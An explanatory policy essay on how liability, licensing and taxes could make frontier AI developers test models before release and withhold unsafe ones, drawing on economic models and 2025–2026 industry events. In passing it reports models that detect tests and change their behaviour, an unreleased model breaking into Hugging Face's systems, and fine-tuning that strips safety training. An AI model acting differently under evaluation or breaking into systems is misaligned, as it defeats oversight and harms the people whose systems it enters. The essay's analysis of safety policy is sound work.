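# How liability and licensing rules can make AI developers look for dangers before release and hold back unsafe models

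## What a developer decides before release, and the two kinds of rule that can change it

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer, and some of the same skills would help someone break into a bank's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. Developers can check a new model for such dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, which is called pre-deployment testing. If the results are bad or leave too much doubt, the developer can hold the model back by delaying, restricting or cancelling its release.

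A developer spends time and money when it tests a model or holds it back, and most of the people this protects are strangers. Two kinds of legal rule can change these decisions, which the developer otherwise makes alone. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it has happened, usually through a lawsuit. Approval regulation, also called licensing, keeps a model off the market until an authority permits its release.

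### How much to test

Testing requires staff, computing power and fees for outside experts, and it takes weeks in which a rival may release first. Developers therefore tend to start with cheaper tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, quotes OpenAI's policy. Under it, OpenAI begins with "scalable evaluations" and can then go on to "deep dives", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside groups. OpenAI decides how far the testing goes, since it promises independent testing of a model's abilities only where it judges that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

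For weapons and hacking risks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods, which address quite different questions: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

An automated assessment scores the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It is quick, and the developer can repeat it on every version of the model. It shows what the model can answer or do under test conditions. OpenAI ran tests of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it themselves. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's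 estimate for human experts. These results are a reason to worry, but they don't show whether a person using the model could make anything dangerous.

Red-teaming means attacking the model to see whether it will produce something harmful. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that testers usually stop as soon as the harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

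An uplift trial makes that comparison. In the simplest design, researchers give the same task to two groups, one using the model and one using conventional tools, and the difference in performance is the uplift. Of the three methods, this comes closest to measuring how much more harm people could do because the model exists, which is what a regulator wants to know. It is also slow, and the result depends on who takes part. A trial with biology undergraduates would reveal little about how much the model would help a state weapons laboratory. Zhang complains that developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind, which makes their results hard to compare.

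A developer can also learn by running a limited trial with a small group before general release. It sees how people behave with the model in practice, but the trial creates some exposure to whatever is wrong with the model.

All these methods are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". One reason is that testers may not have tried whatever would expose the danger. Another is that models change after the test. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes research in which a little extra training removed a model's safety behaviour for as little as 200 dollars, and other work in which adding tools gave models new dangerous abilities. Some models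 can also now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Anthropic ran into the problem in the same month as Krueger's testimony. Zhang recounts that the company had extensively tested Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, but still could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. On this evidence, a rule that required proof of safety would block every model. Whoever writes the rule has to specify how much testing is enough and how much doubt may remain afterward.

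### What to write down, and whom to tell

A tester who finds something alarming can write it up in detail, mention it in a meeting, or not report it. The company then decides whom to tell outside the team. The usual public document is a model card (or "system card"), which is released with the model and describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. The developer chooses what to include unless a law dictates the contents.

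Engineers need a good written record of a model's risks to fix them, but the same record would be very useful to a victim's lawyer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that fear of lawsuits could lead companies to investigate or document their models' risks less than they should. A badly designed rule can therefore reduce testing.

Outsiders may soon see somewhat more. An accord with the White House gives AI companies until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

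### Whether to fix it

To repair a model, the developer can train it further so that it refuses certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch accounts for suspicious use, check who its users are, and guard the weights against theft. None of these has proved sufficient alone, so developers combine them and hope that each will stop what the others miss. Someone should then test the model again, since the repairs may not have worked.

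Repairs can also make the product worse. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some medical students' questions, and customers notice. The Centre for Future Generations describes a similar concern at Uber, where engineers had disabled an emergency brake before the fatal self-driving crash of 2018 because they worried that it would make the car overcautious and look worse than competitors' cars.

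### Whether to release widely, to a few, or not at all

A developer can limit a model to its own staff, give access to selected customers, or offer it to everyone through a website or a paid connection. In all these cases the model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can tighten a filter, cut off a user or shut the model down. The developer can also publish the weights, but it then permanently gives up that control, because people copy, modify and share them. If it later finds a danger it missed before release, it cannot fix the copies that others already have.

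Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that test results should determine where a model falls on this range, from unrestricted release through release with safeguards to no release. Many large developers have since put similar if-then commitments in their safety policies, promising to apply a stated safeguard if a model crosses a stated threshold of ability. In 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Mythos model instead of releasing it generally, because of the model's hacking abilities. But under these policies the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. Zhang notes that the policies remain largely untested and may not hold under pressure.

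OpenAI made the opposite decision about gpt-oss. It judged that releasing the weights could add new biological capabilities to those already available, but it released the model. It could argue that the marginal risk (the extra danger from this one release) was smaller than the raw score suggested, because other leading open-weight models performed about as well on the same test. That argument may well have been right, but every developer in a close race can make it about every model, and the small increases can still add up to a large rise in total risk.

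Holding a model back does not remove all the danger. Outsiders can steal it, staff can leak it, and the company can misuse it or lose control of it internally. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, got out in a way the company had not intended.

### Why a bad result can change nothing

Suppose a company expects to earn a large sum by releasing a model on schedule. It weighs this against the expected cost of a disaster, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the part of the damage the company would bear. A bad test result raises its estimate of that chance. But if the company would bear almost none of the damage, its expected cost stays small however high the chance, and releasing still looks like the better choice. Even an important finding then leaves the decision unchanged, and a company that foresees this has little reason to pay for the test.

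A duty only to test achieves less than it seems to, because a developer can run every required test, file the results and release the model anyway. Testing matters only if a developer that ignores a bad result loses a permission it needs, pays a fine or damages, or at least loses customers.

Developers already bear some of the damage through lawsuits and harm to their reputations, and the Mythos decision shows that a company may hold back a model even when no law requires it. It is much less clear whether the company would do the same if a rival were one month behind.

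Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning makes money for its owner but keeps the neighbours awake. The social optimum is the choice that is best once everyone's costs and benefits are counted. For the bar, it is the closing time after which another hour of music would harm the neighbours more than it would benefit the owner and the customers, which is probably earlier than three.

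For AI too, the socially optimal amount of testing is more than a developer would choose if it considered only itself, but less than the most it could do, because delay also harms people. A model that helps researchers find a drug benefits patients who never paid the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn against using liability carelessly, because if developers pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit, some will shelve models that would have made the world better off.

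### The two levers

Liability for accidents falls mostly under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law already covers AI developers without a new statute, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The victim has to show that the developer's conduct caused the harm and, in most cases, that the conduct was careless. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for dangers before releasing a model.

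How strongly liability encourages a developer to look for dangers depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one who was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed when the cyclist fell into the lane probably is not, and so would owe nothing. Under strict liability, care is no defence. The owner of an escaped tiger pays for the harm it does, however good the cage was. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add to it.

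Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing negligence law, but they stress that the question is unsettled. Some courts may treat the criminal's act as unforeseeable, or decline for other reasons to hold a manufacturer liable for it. Courts rely heavily on industry standards and safety statutes to judge what care was reasonable, so testing practices that become normal among developers can turn into something close to a legal minimum.

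Approval regulation acts before release. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until it has tested it properly, and aviation, power generation and banking require similar permissions. For AI, the authority would specify the evidence it wants, and the developer could not release the model or earn revenue from it until that evidence satisfied the authority. A bad or missing result would therefore cost the developer revenue immediately. Under liability, the same result only makes a future payment more likely, and the developer pays only if the harm occurs, the victim can trace it and a court agrees.

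Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to develop a model, since a dangerous model can do damage before anyone releases it. They thought either kind of licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and in 2023 they worried that licensing would be excessive for the models that existed then.

As an intermediate option, legislatures can impose a duty, such as publishing a safety plan, and punish a breach even if no one gets hurt.

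As of December 2026, the European Commission may request under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's has taken effect, on 1 January 2026 according to KPMG. No US federal law requires approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review that President Trump ordered in June as voluntary, but it also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

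## Measuring how far a developer's own incentives fall short

How strong a rule needs to be depends on how far developers would fall short of the social optimum without it. What developers have done when no law forced them gives a rough estimate of this shortfall. Calculating what a profit-seeking company would do gives a more precise estimate, as long as the numbers used are plausible.

### What developers have done unforced

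The clearest case of restraint is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale in April 2026. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix such flaws before attackers found them.

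This cost Anthropic money, because it promised up to $100 million in free credits and gave up revenue from public sales. But participants pay once the credits run out, and Anthropic always meant to sell models of this strength widely. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was working "as quickly as we can" to do so, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had good enough safeguards. According to mythos.one, a personal site about the model, Anthropic put Mythos-class models on general release on 9 June and sent high-risk requests to a different model.

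The public therefore waited about nine weeks. Anthropic had unusually good reasons to wait. It warned that such abilities would soon spread to others, which suggests it thought itself ahead. Some of the companies most exposed to the flaws, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, so a disaster would have hurt its business directly. The episode is good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay under those conditions, but weak evidence about a developer in second place that faces a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the model's abilities also gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal it.

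OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026, after an accident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would have "critical" hacking abilities, as its safety policy defines them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for models meant for release, and an open-ended hold on the largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, it concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

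These are real costs, and OpenAI said it chose to take them on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also denied it was simply reacting to the break-in. Still, the pause came after the break-in, and by then OpenAI was rewriting the safety policy whose thresholds its models had started to reach.

There is less evidence about testing itself. When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. One would expect competition to shorten reviews, but press reports about one company don't establish a trend, and the shorter reviews could be more efficient.

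### What the companies promise

Anthropic has weakened its promises to hold back unsafe models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy included a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

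The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead.
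- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The developer is not bound to pause when a careless rival is close, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. It reasons that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

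OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a written safety argument before the general release of a model with critical capabilities. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant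 organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is the usual argument for an escape clause, though the warning itself is not one.

By July 2026, these three companies and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on developers' safety practices. Some cited conditions that depend on what competitors do. These conditions weaken the commitment in a close race, when a developer gains most from releasing early, though a conditional promise may be more honest than an absolute one the company would abandon under pressure.

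### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of having a flaw that would cause $500 billion of harm. A test costs $1 billion and has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The developer can fix any flaw it finds, and it will release the model whether or not it tests.

The value of the test is the chance of a flaw, times the chance that the test finds it, times the loss avoided. For society that is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 billion, or $8 billion, eight times the test's $1 billion cost. The test is worth nothing to a developer that pays no damages. If a developer can lose at most $40 billion, perhaps because it owns nothing more, the test is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $40 billion, or $0.64 billion, to it. Both values are below the cost of the test, so neither developer runs it.

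Now suppose engineers suspect a flaw they cannot fix, so the choice is between releasing the model and holding it back. Release is worth $2 billion. Holding back is better for society once the risk exceeds 0.4%, because the risk multiplied by the $500 billion harm is then more than $2 billion. The developer with $40 billion to lose holds back only once the risk exceeds 5%. If the risk is 2%, this developer expects to gain $2 billion and lose $0.8 billion, so it releases the model even though the expected harm to everyone is $10 billion.

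| Who decides | Most it can lose | What it thinks the test is worth | Tests? | Holds back an unfixable model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 billion | $8 billion | Yes | 0.4% |
| Developer that pays no damages | Nothing | Nothing | No | Never |
| Developer with limited funds | $40 billion | $0.64 billion | No | 5% |
| Fully liable developer that puts the risk at 0.2% | $500 billion | $0.8 billion | No | 0.4%, by its own estimate |

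The developer with limited funds bears $40 billion of a $500 billion harm, or 8%. It therefore values the test at 8% of its true worth and tolerates a risk 12.5 times too high. These ratios don't depend on what the test costs or how much the release earns.

However, the two decisions need different amounts of correction. The developer would buy the test if it stood to lose more than $62.5 billion, because 0.02 × 0.8 × $62.5 billion equals the test's $1 billion cost. A rule could therefore get this test done without making the developer bear the whole $500 billion loss. But when a flaw cannot be fixed, the developer would have to face the whole loss to make the right choice at every level of risk, or someone else would have to make the choice.

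The example counts only the developer's $2 billion gain from the release, but other people usually benefit too. If the release were worth $10 billion in total, with the developer still gaining $2 billion, society's threshold would rise to 2%, and the developer's would be only 2.5 times too high. An estimate that counts the harms to other people but not the benefits to them will overstate the gap.

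### Harm that falls on outsiders

In the example, $460 billion of the harm falls on people the developer will never compensate, partly because its funds are limited and partly because lawsuits are hard to win.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to any firm that uses AI agents. Checking an agent's output takes skilled people's time. A firm will skip the check if it expects to lose less from a failure than the check would cost, which leaves everyone else to bear the rest of the risk. Firms therefore check too little when they bear too small a fraction of the harm. The developer in the worked example makes the same choice when it skips a $1 billion test because its own benefit from testing is only $0.64 billion.

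Harmful unchecked work can be modeled as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share that people can check, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people intended, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, people can check half of it, and τ is 0.9, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units, do hidden damage.

Catalini and colleagues expect people to be able to check a shrinking share of AI work, because that work keeps getting cheaper while human attention does not. Firms will be tempted to save money by having one AI system check another, but two similar systems are likely to miss the same mistakes. If this is right, the gap will widen as models improve. The argument is theoretical, though, and it is more about businesses that use AI than about developers that test it before release.

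### Optimism about the risk

A developer that would pay for all the harm can still make the wrong choice if it underestimates the risk. In the example, the test is worth its cost to such a developer only if 0.8 × $500 billion × its estimate of the risk is at least $1 billion. A developer that puts the risk below 0.25% will skip the test, even though the true risk is 2%. Raising its liability further would help only if damages exceeded the harm.

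Optimism also compounds the effect of limited funds. A developer that bears 8% of the harm and believes the risk is a quarter of its actual size behaves as if it bore 2% and judged the risk correctly.

Regulators have no agreed figure for how much to correct developers' incentives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes in its model that developers are more optimistic than society, but it also points to a split among the field's pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, considers such fears overblown.

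Optimism about risk can matter even if developers are not optimistic on average. Suppose five companies have similar models with the same suspected flaw, and their estimates of the risk scatter evenly around the truth. The company with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to release its model. If it does, the public faces the risk however careful the other four were.

### Safety knowledge that rivals get free

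A developer that discovers a new kind of flaw, or a better way to block dangerous requests, often helps its competitors too, because they can read the published results, hire its staff or copy the method. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safety measure if that measure is clearly better than its own and no harder to put in place.

The copying is good for the public, but it weakens the reason to pay for the discovery. Suppose five developers each have $40 billion at stake, and there is a 2% chance that all their models have the same flaw. All five could learn from a single $1 billion test whether their models have the flaw and how to fix it. The test is worth $3.2 billion to the five together, so they would profit by splitting the cost. But it is worth only $0.64 billion to each developer, so none of them will pay for it alone.

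Economists call street lighting a public good because many people benefit from it and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay. The usual ways to pay for a public good are to fund it jointly or to require everyone to contribute. Developers could jointly fund tests for common dangers without a law requiring it. Joint funding works much less well for flaws peculiar to one company's model, since other developers gain little from finding them.

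### Racing

Competition also gives developers more to lose by taking care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

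A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself. When e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A little more care has two effects. It makes a victory safer, which matters in the one case out of n in which the team wins, where n is the number of teams. It also reduces the chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each lost victory costs the team e × s. The two effects balance when

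s = μ / (n × e),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a care level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take complete care, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill decides most of the result.

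Disaster can become more likely when all the teams know each other's skill. The leader's level of care then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, because if it took any more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With two teams, and μ and e again equal to 1, the lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows much the same logic, and in the model a leader tied with the second team takes no care at all.

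The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has a single prize and a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and share the market. But every team in the model takes too little care even though it would suffer fully from a disaster, so the result doesn't depend on harm to outsiders.

Developers in a commercial race compete for customers. Suppose a developer has $100 billion at stake, which makes the test in the worked example worth $1.6 billion to it. It would pay the test's $1 billion price. But if testing takes a month, and $1 billion of profit goes to a rival in the meantime, the test costs the developer $2 billion in total, so it releases the model untested. Society loses much less than that second $1 billion, because the rival earns the profit and the customers still get a model.

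A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove much of this private loss, because no developer would fall behind the others. Anthropic argues for something similar, in which third parties would judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. It has an interest in slowing its less careful rivals, but the race model supports its reasoning.

### What reputation and customers can do

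A company could lose its customers, its staff and much of its market value after a disaster, whatever the courts decided. If those losses and any damages came to more than $62.5 billion, the developer in the worked example would pay for the test without any new rule. Business customers also suffer when a model misbehaves, and they will pay more for one that doesn't.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how much that demand leads a provider to invest in safety. Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The firms save money by using the model but lose some of it through accidents. Both the provider and the firms can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer. Tsoy assumes that the provider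 pays no damages and that accidents don't hurt its reputation. The provider still invests in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. They tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition has the opposite effect in the race model, where safety slows a firm down instead of making it more competitive. However, tougher competition also cuts the firms' profits, which can weaken their incentive to invest.

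The provider may still collect too little safety data, because it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain through bargaining. Suppose also that the firms do some safety training themselves, and that the data helps them in proportion to the square root of its amount. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. A legal minimum can correct this, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market.

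Tsoy limits these results to everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model has only one provider, so it also leaves out racing between developers. Within those limits, the results are a good reason not to regulate every chatbot defect, since customers notice such failures and can leave.

Customers have no such chance when a catastrophe is rare. In the worked example, 98 out of 100 untested models would have no flaw. A developer that skipped the test would usually release sooner, charge less and have as good a safety record as a careful rival.

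## Choosing between liability and approval

The choice between liability and approval depends mostly on who can judge the risk and whether a developer that caused a disaster would pay for the damage.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell compared the two systems on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment should be regulated directly. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm.

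Liability works better when companies know more than officials, because it lets companies act on what they know. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its testers found and what a repair would cost. An official has to get most of this from the developer. The advantage is smaller for rare disasters, which nobody has observed. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and what they still lack. And an authority that sees every developer's results may notice a danger that looks like random variation in any one company's tests.

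Developers' limited ability to pay is a strong reason against relying on liability for the largest harms. The developer in the worked example has $40 billion to lose, so a $500 billion disaster is no worse for it than a $40 billion one. This problem doesn't arise with everyday harms, because any frontier developer can pay a customer who lost money after a chatbot gave bad advice.

A company also discounts damages by the chance that nobody will sue it successfully. Victims are less likely to sue if they cannot trace the harm or if each loses only a little. Both are likely with AI. Investigators who find a computer worm may not be able to tell which model was used to write it, or whether the criminal could have written it without one. If the criminal ran a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of it. A fraud that costs a million people $20 each gives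 none of them much reason to hire a lawyer, unless they can sue as a group.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than approval, because courts act only after someone suffers harm. An approval authority has to examine every model, including the 98 out of 100 that have no flaw in the worked example. This is a good argument against licensing every app that uses AI, but a weak one against licensing frontier models, because few companies make them. If each review cost $100 million, reviewing 100 models would cost $10 billion, while the two flawed ones could do $1 trillion of harm. Delay may well be a bigger drawback than the cost of the reviews, because users have to wait for all 98 harmless models too.

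For catastrophic harm, there are two reasons to favour approval over liability, which are that the developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage and that it may escape being sued. The main argument for liability is that the developer knows more about the risks than the regulator does. For ordinary harm, liability works well by most of these criteria.

### Using both

A government can use both systems, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when it should. In his model, a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimises

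x + p(x) × h.

A company that faces liability minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is less),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the most the company can pay. If victims of a disaster had a 50% chance of suing, the developer in the worked example would take as much care as if the $500 billion disaster did $20 billion of harm.

The regulator in the model cannot tell companies apart, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

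An invented example shows how liability and approval can complement each other. Suppose five companies could each cause $100 million of harm and three could each cause $900 million. A company that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). Every company can pay for all the harm it causes, but victims sue only 64% of the time.

| | Best for society | Liability alone | One standard alone | Both |
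|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care by each safer company | $9 million | $7 million | $19 million | $9 million |
| Care by each more dangerous company | $29 million | $23 million | $19 million | $23 million |
| Total cost of care and expected harm | $272 million | $279 million | $312 million | $276.5 million |

Under liability alone, every company spends too little. If the government uses only regulation, the best single standard is $19 million, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. If it uses both, it can lower the standard to $9 million, because the threat of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous companies spend $23 million.

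Suppose no company can pay more than $100 million. Under liability, the more dangerous companies then spend only $7 million each, the same as the safer ones. The regulator has to raise the standard back to $19 million, and liability adds nothing because no company spends more than the standard requires.

Catastrophic AI risk looks more like this second case, so a government should not relax an approval test for catastrophic dangers just because victims can also sue. But a licensing authority that examines frontier models one at a time should do better than Shavell's regulator, because it can demand more of the dangerous ones.

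Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson also found that the two systems can complement each other, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They considered companies that don't know how much care a court will later call reasonable, and so may take too little or too much. A minimum standard corrects for too little care, and the government should set it lower than it would if regulation worked alone. AI developers are in a similar position, because the law on what counts as reasonable testing is still unsettled.

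An authority may also be able to order a product off the market after approving it, as in the model in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018). A company tests a product, then either abandons it or releases it and keeps learning about it while it is on sale. The company earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

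The best mix of liability and approval depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If others get little of it, the authority should approve and withdraw products exactly when that is best for society, and liability should apply as well. Liability here serves to discourage excessive testing, because a company that gains from approval and loses nothing from a harmful product will keep paying for tests in the hope of a favourable result.

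If outsiders get much of the benefit, as they do from a vaccine, the company has too little reason to keep testing a promising product, and liability makes this worse. The authority should then drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues see a similar pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer products need little approval but face serious liability, aircraft go through fairly lenient certification and face serious liability, and drugs must go through clinical trials but face few lawsuits.

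An AI model that speeds up medical research is somewhat like a vaccine, so its developer could use this result to argue for protection from lawsuits once an authority has approved the model. The argument is reasonable for harms that stop when the product is withdrawn, as the result assumes. It is much weaker for a pathogen made with the AI's help, because the pathogen would keep spreading after the developer shut the AI down.

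### When damages work and when they fail

Guerreiro and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to AI. In their model, one developer has built an AI system that it could sell to N people. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or run a trial with some of these people. In the second, it either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it.

The developer charges each user a price equal to their net benefit, which is what the system is worth to them minus any harm they expect it to do them. But each user also causes some harm to everyone in the population, for example by making fraud or political polarisation worse. The developer suffers χ (chi) times as much of this harm as an ordinary person does, where χ is 0 if the harm doesn't affect the developer and 1 if the developer suffers as much as anyone else.

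Without regulation, the developer releases the system if

net benefit per user ≥ χ × the developer's estimate of the harm,

where the harm is what one user does to one other person. Release is good for society only if

net benefit per user ≥ (N + χ) × society's estimate of the harm.

Suppose the population is 1,000, χ is 1 and the net benefit is $100. The developer releases the system unless it expects each user to do more than $100 of harm to each person. Release benefits society only if that expected harm is below about 10 cents, because each user harms 1,000 people and the developer.

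If the developer must pay for all the harm it does to the population, it counts N + χ times its own estimate of the harm. If it also agrees with society about the risk, its rule is the same as society's, so it makes the right decisions about both trials and release without an official having to judge the system in advance.

A developer that is liable for harm can still release a system it should hold back if it is too optimistic about the risk. Suppose society expects each user to do 20 cents of harm to each person, or about $200 in total. The benefit is only $100, so nobody should release the system. But a developer that expects 5 cents of harm to each person thinks release will cost it about $50, so it goes ahead. The government could correct this developer's decision by quadrupling damages, but that would make a developer that judged the risk correctly far too cautious, and the government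 cannot observe what either developer believes. No multiple of damages would deter a developer that thinks harm is impossible.

Damages can also fail to deter an unsafe release when everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of doing $2,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $200, again twice the benefit. If the developer can pay no more than its revenue of $100 per user, it expects to pay only about $10 per user, so it releases the system.

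A tax that the developer pays at release works better in both cases. The government would charge $200 per user, based on its estimate of the expected harm. This would take everything the developer earns, leaving the developer no reason to release the system. In the model, such a simple tax can always produce the right decision about full release.

Under the tax, an optimistic developer runs too large a trial because it expects good results and a profitable release afterwards. To correct this, the government would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic so that they pay less.

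Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, would use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the chance that victims don't sue. One reason is that a court needs to know only the harm that happened, while a tax office has to estimate harm in advance. This is an advantage for frequent harms, such as bad advice, but not for a disaster that society cannot accept even once.

### How mandatory trials and approval succeed

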